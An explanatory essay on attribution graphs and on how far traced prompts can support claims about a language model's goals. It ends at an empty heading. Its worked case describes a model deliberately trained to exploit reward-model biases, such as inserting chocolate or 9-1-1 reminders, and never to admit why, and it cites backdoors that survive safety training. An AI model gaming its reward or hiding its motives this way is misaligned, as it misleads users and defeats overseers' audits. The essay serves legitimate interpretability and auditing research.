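# From Attribution Graphs on Chosen Prompts to Claims About a Model's Goals

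## What one attribution graph explains

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model produced one piece of output in response to one prompt. Its nodes are small units of computation, and its arrows show how strongly each unit raised or lowered the activity of others. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe what happens inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave attribution graphs their current form in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

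Many people who read attribution graphs want to know more than why the model produced one word, such as whether it is trying to please its graders or has a hidden goal. Investigators of AI misbehavior already face such questions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the Anthropic team's shift from trying to fully decompose models toward nearer-term safety work, and notes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A claim about a model's goals covers every situation the model might meet. How much a graph of one situation can add to that claim depends on how researchers build the graph.

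### Tokens, layers, attention and features

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and special characters. It produces one token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities.

Between input and output, the model keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer typically has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much information that position receives from each earlier one. The MLP processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called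 neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs.

Neurons make poor nodes for a diagram because a single neuron often responds to several things with no obvious connection. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they must spread each concept over many neurons. Anthropic's researchers therefore fitted a second set of learned units, called features, to the model. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes.

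### The replacement model

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence in training, and the output would be identical either way.

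The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

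Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder, and leaving attention as it was, gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but only roughly matches it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of these prompts.

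That match is too loose to explain one particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators (rescaling factors inside the model) at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Because the error terms guarantee this agreement, it is not evidence that the two models work by the same steps.

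### Edges

Freezing attention makes the arithmetic simple. The graph has nodes for active features, for the tokens of the prompt, for error terms and for candidate output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target feature *t* has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the connection weight between the two. The weight adds up all the direct routes from what the source writes to what the target reads, whether through the residual stream or through the frozen attention. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its input, and the feature is active if that input passes a threshold.

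In an invented example, a "Texas" feature sits on the token "Dallas" with activation 4, and a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the output "Austin", sits on the last token of the prompt. Information can pass between the two positions only through attention. An attention component gives the "Dallas" position a weight of 0.6, and the information it carries matches the "say Austin" feature's input direction with strength 0.5. The connection weight is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.8, an error term 0.3 and an inhibiting feature −0.2, so the total input is 2.1. With a threshold of 1.5, the "say Austin" feature is active. Without the edge from "Texas", its input would be 0.9 and it would be inactive.

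In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the same algorithm to the open Qwen-3 models. They stress that such values are exact only given the attention patterns and normalization denominators of the specific input.

### Pruning and grouping

A raw graph is too large to read, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to one, then add up the strengths of all paths of any length from a node to the output. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, this sum is M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. They keep only the nodes that together carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained.

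The cutoff is a matter of judgment, and the paper describes its own choice as arbitrary. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a lenient cutoff left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter cutoff left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

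Researchers then group the surviving nodes by hand according to the role they play on this prompt, partly because transcoders often split one concept among several narrower features. In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" group contains several features, including one that responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect is irrelevant to the question about Dallas but might matter on another prompt. A group's name therefore describes what its features have in common on the traced prompt, and the same features might need a different name elsewhere.

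### The Dallas graph and its tests

After grouping the features, Lindsey and colleagues could read off the two-step path. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which also promote the "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct positive connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Both routes contribute to the answer, so even here the model appears to combine reasoning with recall.

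All of this describes the replacement model. Researchers check it with interventions on the original model, in which they suppress, boost or swap internal units and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, then suppressed each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

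The most telling test swapped features between two prompts. The researchers traced a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a matching graph that ran through "California" to "Sacramento". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" features from the other graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". This should not have happened if the model had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin. Swapping in other places worked too, though some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

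Interventions of this kind are good but imperfect evidence. Researchers usually hold the altered features fixed over a range of layers, and within that range the results are guaranteed to agree with the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several layer ranges and keep the one with the largest effect, which favors confirmation. They also hold attention patterns fixed during these tests. In a broader check, they compared one feature's influence on another, as computed from the graph, with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonable one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers, so a long chain in a graph deserves less trust than a short one.

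### Why the result is local

Error terms and attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt, so a graph built with one prompt's values describes only that prompt. In the invented example, suppose a different wording lowers the attention weight on "Dallas" from 0.6 to 0.1. The connection weight drops to 0.05, the edge to 0.2 and the total input to 1.1, so the "say Austin" feature no longer activates, even though "Texas" is as active as before. Only the part of a connection that runs directly through the residual stream keeps the same weight on every prompt.

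Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve near one point with a simpler function. The function matches the curve at that point and stays close to it nearby, but diverges farther away. The comparison doesn't establish how large the region of close agreement is. The Oakland prompt uses a parallel mechanism, but the researchers learned this by tracing it and could not have learned it from the Dallas graph.

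Freezing attention also means that a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks tokens following "(b)", but it does not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. A goal could likewise change which parts of a conversation the model draws on, and the graph would show only the consequences. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity was decisive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default for questions, and familiar names suppress them. An ordinary graph of a confident answer does not show that suppression.

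A graph also explains only one output token. Hanna and Ameisen traced the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues with "an". Their graph contains features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet produced, and these features help to select "an" over "a". So a graph for one token can reveal preparation for a later one, but this graph still explains only the "an". Explaining every token of a three-hundred-token reply would take three hundred graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

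### Graphs on the model's own neurons

An attribution graph does not require a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues said from the start that graphs could be built on raw neurons, although neurons did markedly worse than learned features in their tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had used a weak version of the neuron method. With a better way of computing influence, they found neuron circuits as small and as faithful as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders.

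They also repeated the Dallas experiment on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tracing picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 by hand. These fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic team had found, and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. Changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions of the same form. A later paper by the same four researchers, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and labeling of nodes, which removes some of the manual work of reading a graph.

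Work from autumn 2026 strengthens the case for using neurons as the unit of analysis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and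 estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in the later layers of many models, over half of all transcoder feature activations come from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next, so two teams who fit transcoders to the same model may get graphs with partly different nodes. Strong neuron activations are about as easy to interpret as strong feature activations, but weaker neuron activations are harder to interpret than weaker feature activations. Neuron graphs also accounted for less of the output than graphs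 from one of the two transcoder families compared.

Using every neuron eliminates the transcoder's reconstruction error, but the graph is no less local. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention patterns and normalization at their values for each input, along with part of each neuron's response.

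## Stating the claim: from one output to a goal of the whole model

An attribution graph explains one output, whereas a claim such as "the model is trying to please its users" covers far more situations than anyone could trace. Research papers often blur this difference in their wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The ratings were based on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects how easily the wording could mislead a reader, not how many findings are wrong. One common pattern was to state a result from a single set of prompts as if it held everywhere.

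### Five claims

In an invented example, a model reviews essays on a website. One user submits a weak essay, the model calls it "excellent", and researchers trace that word with an attribution graph. The graph runs from features for "the user wrote this" to features that promote praise. We can call this mechanism M. The researchers might make any of five claims, each broader than the last.

1. The single-prompt claim: on this prompt, the model produced this output through M.
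2. The population claim: M operates on at least a share *s* of the prompts in a population P. For example, M operates on at least 80% of the requests for feedback that the website received in March.
3. The disposition claim: in most situations of type C, including situations that have never occurred, the model would do B. For example, it would praise a weak essay if the user claimed to have written it.
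4. The goal claim: there is an outcome G such that, in any situation where the model can affect G, it tends to do whatever would bring G about. For example, it works to win its users' approval, through praise, agreement or anything else the situation offers.
5. The absence claim: for every goal G of kind K, the goal claim is false. For example, the model has no goal that involves deceiving its users.

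A claim further down the list does not always imply the ones above it. For example, the disposition claim leaves out M, because a model could be disposed to praise essays through several different mechanisms.

The list ranks claims by how many situations they cover, which is separate from how good the causal evidence is. Joshi and colleagues rank causal evidence with Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Correlations are on the lowest rung and the effects of interventions are on the middle one. The top rung holds counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a certain internal change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request. Even a top-rung result about one prompt doesn't carry over to other prompts unless researchers also have a model of how the system's parts depend on one another.

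### One prompt and a population of prompts

An intervention can refute a claim about a single prompt. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had still answered "Austin" after researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features, the two-step account of the Dallas prompt would have lost most of its support. A defender of that account could still have argued that another pathway produced the answer, since several pathways may each be enough to produce the same output.

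A fair sample of prompts from P refutes a claim about P if M operates on a much smaller share of the sample than the claim requires, but a single exception does not. The claim therefore has to state both the share and the population. Otherwise, no number of exceptions can refute a statement such as "the model plans its rhymes."

Rhyming poems also show why it can be hard to count how often a model uses a mechanism. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned-word features in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. A mechanism's absence from a graph is therefore only partial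 evidence that the model didn't use it.

### Dispositions and masks

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way whenever certain conditions hold. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), being struck is the stimulus condition and shattering is the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do B in conditions C if and only if it would do B if C held.

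Philosophers have found counterexamples to this analysis in both directions. A mask blocks the manifestation of a disposition without removing the disposition. For example, packing material can stop a struck glass from breaking, though the glass is still as fragile as before. A mimicker produces the manifestation in something that lacks the disposition. Suppose someone hates styrofoam so much that they tear apart a styrofoam dish when they hear the distinctive sound it makes when struck. The dish then breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile.

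Both kinds of interference can occur with language models. The website's operator might put the instruction "be blunt" before every user's message, and a model disposed to flatter would show no sign of that disposition. A model without the disposition would praise every essay if the instruction were "open with a compliment".

The person making the claim can state conditions that rule out known masks, for example "the model praises weak essays when the user claims to have written them and no instruction asks for bluntness". The philosopher David Lewis favored this way of dealing with masks. A vaguer condition such as "under normal conditions" could turn the claim into "the model praises weak essays except when it doesn't", which no evidence could refute.

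The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead proposed requiring B in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This tolerates a few masked cases and allows one model to be more disposed to flatter than another. However, there are infinitely many possible cases, and nobody has a settled way to weight them. In practice, researchers can refute a disposition claim by finding that the model seldom does B across a wide range of cases of C without the listed masks.

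Philosophers also disagree about whether a mask can be part of the object. Suppose a feature inside the model suppresses praise whenever the user seems to be a teacher. On one view, the model is disposed to flatter everyone but has a built-in mask, and on the other, it is disposed to flatter only users who don't seem to be teachers. Both views predict the same outputs, so the predictions matter more to an investigator than the label.

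A disposition concerns what the model would do, while a mechanism concerns how it does it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, and dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. An attribution graph contains features that were active on one prompt, so it can show a disposition at work on that prompt but may not show one whose conditions the prompt did not meet. Behavior has the same limitation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

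### Goals

A goal is an outcome that the model's behavior is organized to bring about, by different means in different situations. William James illustrated this idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card covering its poles and never move around it, but Romeo, heading for Juliet, will change his path to get over or around a wall between them. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* similarly defines wanting in AI systems as a tendency to keep turning back toward one target whatever gets in the way.

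On this account, a goal is a disposition that specifies an outcome but not the actions that lead to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which someone wants an outcome if they tend to do whatever would bring it about if their beliefs were true. A person who misreads the timetable can still have the goal of catching the train. So an investigator needs to know what the model takes to be true before judging whether its behavior fits a goal.

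The word "goal" can also have a weaker meaning. Chalmers uses it for a counterpart of desire that does not require a mind, and allows that a thermostat aims at a temperature of 70 degrees. A simple thermostat would fail James's test because its only means is switching the heating on or off. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* separates a model's intentions, the objectives it pursues in one episode, from its drives, relatively stable tendencies toward certain actions or outcomes. A graph may be good evidence of an intention on the traced prompt, but the goal claim is about something that persists across episodes.

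To refute the claim that a model has goal G, investigators need a situation where the model could bring G about and has the information to see how, but does something else. Each of these conditions is hard to check. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, and that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal.

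In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigated small grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. With the door gone and the useless key still in place, it reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them. Among its non-optimal moves, 75% went toward the key. The high success rate fits the claim that the model pursues the goal square, while the detours suggest that something else, perhaps a separate tendency to move toward keys, also affects its behavior. These results are consistent with a goal claim that allows for lapses, but not with the claim that reaching the square explains everything the model did.

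Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that the same behavior can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Another reason is that behavior is uninformative when the agent's choices don't affect the outcome. If a maze contains no cheese, random wandering is as good a strategy as any, so we can't tell from the mouse's movements whether it wants cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

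They accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. For a goal claim, this means defining G precisely enough to distinguish it from similar goals in at least some situations. "The model wants to win the user's approval" and "the model wants the user to feel good" predict the same reply to most essays, but different replies to a user who would approve of harsh criticism and feel bad about it.

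The absence claim has all of these difficulties. A single goal of kind K refutes it, but showing that the model has such a goal means defending a goal claim. Supporting the absence claim is harder still, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the situations where the goal would matter. The claim also depends on how K is defined, since "no goal that involves deceiving users" and "no goal that its developers would object to" require very different searches.

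### From graphs to a goal, premise by premise

An argument from a set of graphs to a goal claim needs four premises.

- Correctness: each graph shows how the model really produced the output on its prompt.
- Representativeness: what holds for the traced prompts holds, in roughly the same proportion, for all the situations the claim covers.
- Sameness: the graphs show one mechanism, M, and not several that merely look alike.
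- Purpose: M serves G. It promotes an output because that output would bring G about, and it would promote a different output if that one would do so instead.

If all four hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the model pursues G. The conclusion is still uncertain, because another mechanism could override M when the model has more at stake.

Interventions mainly test correctness, and only in part, as the Dallas experiments showed. Representativeness depends on how the researchers chose their prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and say their selection is undoubtedly biased by what their tools can detect. An existence proof shows that something happens on at least one prompt. Even many such proofs don't show that it happens on most prompts unless the prompts form a fair sample.

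Chalmers discusses a case in which evidence from one kind of prompt did not carry over to another. Researchers found that activations in a middle layer of the model GPT-J were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They edited that layer so that the model answered "Rome", and the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed how the model completed one form of sentence, but had not replaced a single stored fact that the model used whenever the subject came up.

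If a model praises every essay through exactly the same chain of features, its graphs are uniform, but that fixed path resembles the behavior of James's iron filings more than the pursuit of a goal. A model that pursues approval should produce different outputs by different routes when circumstances differ. A claim about a goal requires the part of the mechanism that selects among outputs to stay the same, while the steps that carry out the selected output may vary. Researchers who look for identical graphs could therefore miss a goal or mistake a habit for one.

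The purpose premise also goes beyond what feature labels show. Chalmers notes that when features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it might believe, suppose or aim at the outcome it represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* similarly argues that labeling a feature "honesty" does not establish that the feature plays the right causal role or works in unfamiliar contexts. A goal also doesn't need its own feature. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its behavior is directed at cheese, although it represents only the color.

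### Two models with the same graphs

Suppose the graphs are perfect, and researchers trace two essay-reviewing models, A and B, on the same hundred prompts. In each prompt, a user submits an essay and would be pleased by praise, and both models praise the essay through M.

Model A also has features that detect when a user would prefer something else, such as criticism, a short answer or a joke, and switch the output accordingly. They are inactive on all hundred prompts, so they appear in none of the graphs. Model B lacks them and is otherwise identical. On the traced prompts, the two models have the same activations and outputs, and their graphs match node for node.

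Then a user writes, "My last reviewer flattered me and I failed the course. Find the faults." Model A lists the faults, and model B calls the essay excellent. The claim that the model works to win its users' approval is true of A but not of B, even though all two hundred graphs are correct. A method that uses only the graphs must give the same verdict on both models, so it will be wrong about one of them unless it gives no verdict.

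In terms of probability, the evidence E (the hundred graphs) changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how strongly each predicts it:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Both models are certain to produce these graphs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who began at even odds is still at even odds after any number of perfect graphs from the same kind of prompt. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart an equivalence class. In their example, two iron filings, one of them magnetized, look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, the two essay models can be told apart when a user asks for faults.

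This problem differs from errors that add up along a chain, which shrink as tools improve. If a graph contains a ten-step path and each step is independently correct with probability 0.95, the whole path is correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Better tools increase that probability by raising the 0.95 toward 1. In the two-model case, every step is already certain, yet the uncertainty about the goal is as large as before. Suppressing features in the graphs would not expose the problem either, because it has the same effect in both models. An experimenter could tell the models apart by artificially switching on model A's "wants criticism" feature, but nothing in the graphs indicates that this feature exists.

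Real models can differ in this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites experiments on models that researchers trained to have a backdoor, a behavior that only a certain trigger sets off. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide the behavior instead of removing it. Without the trigger, such a model can look the same as one with no backdoor. Ordinary training may leave similar ambiguity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that an AI could score well in training whether it pursues reward for its own sake, has a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or has an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

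The thought experiment does not show that generalizing from graphs usually fails. A model uses the same limited set of weights on every prompt, which gives some reason to expect it to reuse mechanisms, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for Dallas and Oakland. That expectation supports the representativeness premise, but it has to come from knowledge of how models learn or from further prompts, not from more accurate graphs of the old prompts.

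### Trott's theory of generalizability

Sean Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of when mechanistic claims generalize. He is mainly concerned with generalizing from one model to another, such as predicting which other models are likely to have a circuit found in GPT-2, and why. Most sciences generalize from a representative sample of a defined population. It is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be, partly because the models available for study exist for particular commercial or research reasons.

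It is also unclear what would count as finding the "same" circuit in a second model. Trott proposes that two circuits might correspond in their function, in when they emerge during training, in their depth in the network, in how they interact with other components, or in their position in the space of possible weights. He regards a shared function as the minimum requirement and the other similarities as further grounds for confidence.

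To test the idea, Trott studied attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that attend mainly to the preceding token. He followed them through the training of models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that started from different random weights. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training text in all the models, but their position in the network varied considerably. A finding can therefore generalize in one respect but not another. Trott measured only where the heads directed attention, not what they contributed to the models' predictions, so the study does not establish that they had the same function.

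Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as another dimension of variation that would make the right comparison class even harder to define. But his distinction between sample and population applies directly to them. The traced prompts are a sample, and a claim about the model must state which population of prompts they represent. Function is still the minimum test of whether two graphs show the same mechanism. Position and interactions with other components are easier to compare within one model, because a feature is the same unit in every graph, whereas the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary from one model to the next. Training time and weights can't be used to compare circuits here, since a finished model answers every prompt with the same weights.

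He also considers the objection that interpretability studies individual cases and doesn't need to generalize, and replies that the field has long aimed at universal findings. For prompts, the objection sometimes holds. An investigator who wants to know why a model deleted a customer's files on one occasion may need only a claim about a single prompt. But if the investigator concludes that the model wanted to hide something and would do it again, that is a general claim.

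Researchers have few comparable models to choose from, but they can draw thousands of prompts at random from a log of real conversations. Such a sample can support a population claim about that log. A goal claim also covers situations the log does not contain, such as the model's first chance to act without supervision, and the sample cannot by itself support a claim about those.

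## A worked case: the model trained to please its reward model

The best-known published inference from attribution graphs to a model's goal comes from the same paper as the Dallas example. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced three responses from a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to please its graders, and drew a conclusion about how it behaves in every conversation. Because the researchers planted this goal, readers can check the conclusion against a known answer.

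### How the researchers planted the goal

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second AI system, the reward model, learns to imitate human judgments and scores each response, and training pushes the chatbot toward responses that score highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can score well by exploiting them.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 such errors, which they called reward model biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette. They also supposedly give higher scores to poems followed by a rhyme about the poem, answers touching on law that advise calling 9-1-1, and answers touching on politics that encourage voting.

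The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. They began with synthetic documents, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, which presented the 52 biases as real findings about reward models and attributed them to a fictional University of Oxford study. This stage alone did not make the model exploit the biases. In the second stage, they used supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and held out the other five. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

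The trained model also exploited the five held-out biases. It had learned that reward models score all 52 behaviors highly. Marks and colleagues argue that nothing else connects these behaviors, so a model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five.

All 52 biases appeared in the same documents, so a model that does everything on the Oxford list would pass the held-out test just as well as one that does whatever reward models rate highly. A test can distinguish the two by introducing a bias in the prompt that the model hasn't seen before. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. As a control, they attributed the same kind of preference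 to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap between following reward models' preferences and following the control preferences grew by 11 percentage points over training.

Sheshadri and colleagues' own replication on the open model Llama 3.3 70B gave a more mixed result. After training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, the model exploited the held-out biases, but it favored newly introduced reward-model preferences only slightly more than the controls did, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. A version trained only on high-scoring examples exploited the held-out biases less than before, though they suspect that their data filtering caused this. Similar training recipes can therefore produce goals of different breadth. Even when researchers plant a goal, they need behavioral evidence to establish which goal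 they planted, and that evidence is stronger for the Haiku model.

### One feature in a hundred conversations

Lindsey and colleagues fitted a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features to the Haiku model. The transcoder's training text included the fictional documents but no conversations. They found one feature that represents the idea of reward model biases as the Oxford study describes them. In ordinary documents, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or its biases.

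They then took 100 short questions and statements and put each in the Human/Assistant format, which labels the human's turn and the start of the assistant's reply. They compared these with the same text without the labels. The feature was active in all 100 formatted versions and in only one of the plain ones, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", which happens to relate to one of the biases.

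The researchers also identified five related features, whose most activating texts were harder to interpret. Their results varied more:

| Feature | Active with the Human/Assistant format | Active without it |
|---|---|---|
| Main bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature A | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature B | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature C | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature D | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature E | 100% | 3% |

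Both versions used the same questions, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training tied the concept of reward model biases to the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversations, because this was the simplest way to learn the goal.

On the five-claim scale, this result supports a population claim, since it gives a share (100%) and a population (short questions in the conversation format). That population excludes long conversations and tasks in which the model uses tools. The result also covers only whether a feature is active. It doesn't show that a mechanism operates, because a feature can be active on a prompt without affecting the output.

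### The three graphs

Lindsey and colleagues built graphs to find out whether the model used these features, and chose three prompts on which it showed a known bias.

A user asked for a one-line poem. The model wrote one and then added a second rhyme about the pleasure of writing it. The researchers had held this bias out of training, yet the model showed it in about 85% of sampled responses. They used an attribution graph to trace the word "And", which opens the extra rhyme. The bias features receive their input mainly from features for the Human/Assistant format and for AI. Together with poetry features, they activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished, and some of these promote "And now". Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of an extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. The 48% figure probably comes from a different measurement than the 85% rate,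 since it is much lower.

**Law schools and 9-1-1.** A user asked for the top law schools. The model listed five, then abruptly reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list. The model mentioned 9-1-1, a held-out bias, in 42% of them and encouraged the user to vote, which it had been rewarded for in training, in 56%. In the graph for the first word after the list, the bias features again receive input from the format features. Together with law features, they promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", as well as features for reporting emergencies and for voting. Suppressing the bias features cut mentions of 9-1-1 to three responses in 50 (6%) and encouragement to vote to zero.

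A user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers had rewarded this bias directly. The graph has a route from the bias features to "chocolate", partly through features for baking ingredients, but it is weak. Several stronger routes bypass the bias features and run directly to "chocolate" from features active in recipes unrelated to chocolate, such as one for herbs. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training gave the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate whenever it discusses recipes, alongside its general tendency to please reward models. Even so, pushing the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables".

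That last result is consistent with the graph, because a small contribution can change the answer when the scores are close. In an invented example, the hard-wired routes add 3.0 to the score of "chocolate", the bias features add 0.5, and "vegetables" scores 2.8. Chocolate wins by 3.5 to 2.8. If the bias features were switched off, chocolate would still win by 3.0 to 2.8. If their effect were reversed, so that they subtracted 0.5, chocolate would drop to 2.5 and lose. Negative steering therefore shows that the bias features can influence the answer, but not that the model would have suggested something else without them.

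The hard-wired route matters for the purpose premise, which requires the model to promote an output because that output serves the goal. A link from herbs to chocolate would presumably keep working even if the model learned that reward models no longer scored chocolate highly, so for this answer the graph suggests that the main cause is a habit rather than a goal. The one-word answer alone would not have revealed this. Direct training does not always leave a hard-wired route strong enough to sustain the behavior on its own. Encouragement to vote was also a trained bias, but it disappeared when the bias features were suppressed.

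### What supports the conclusion

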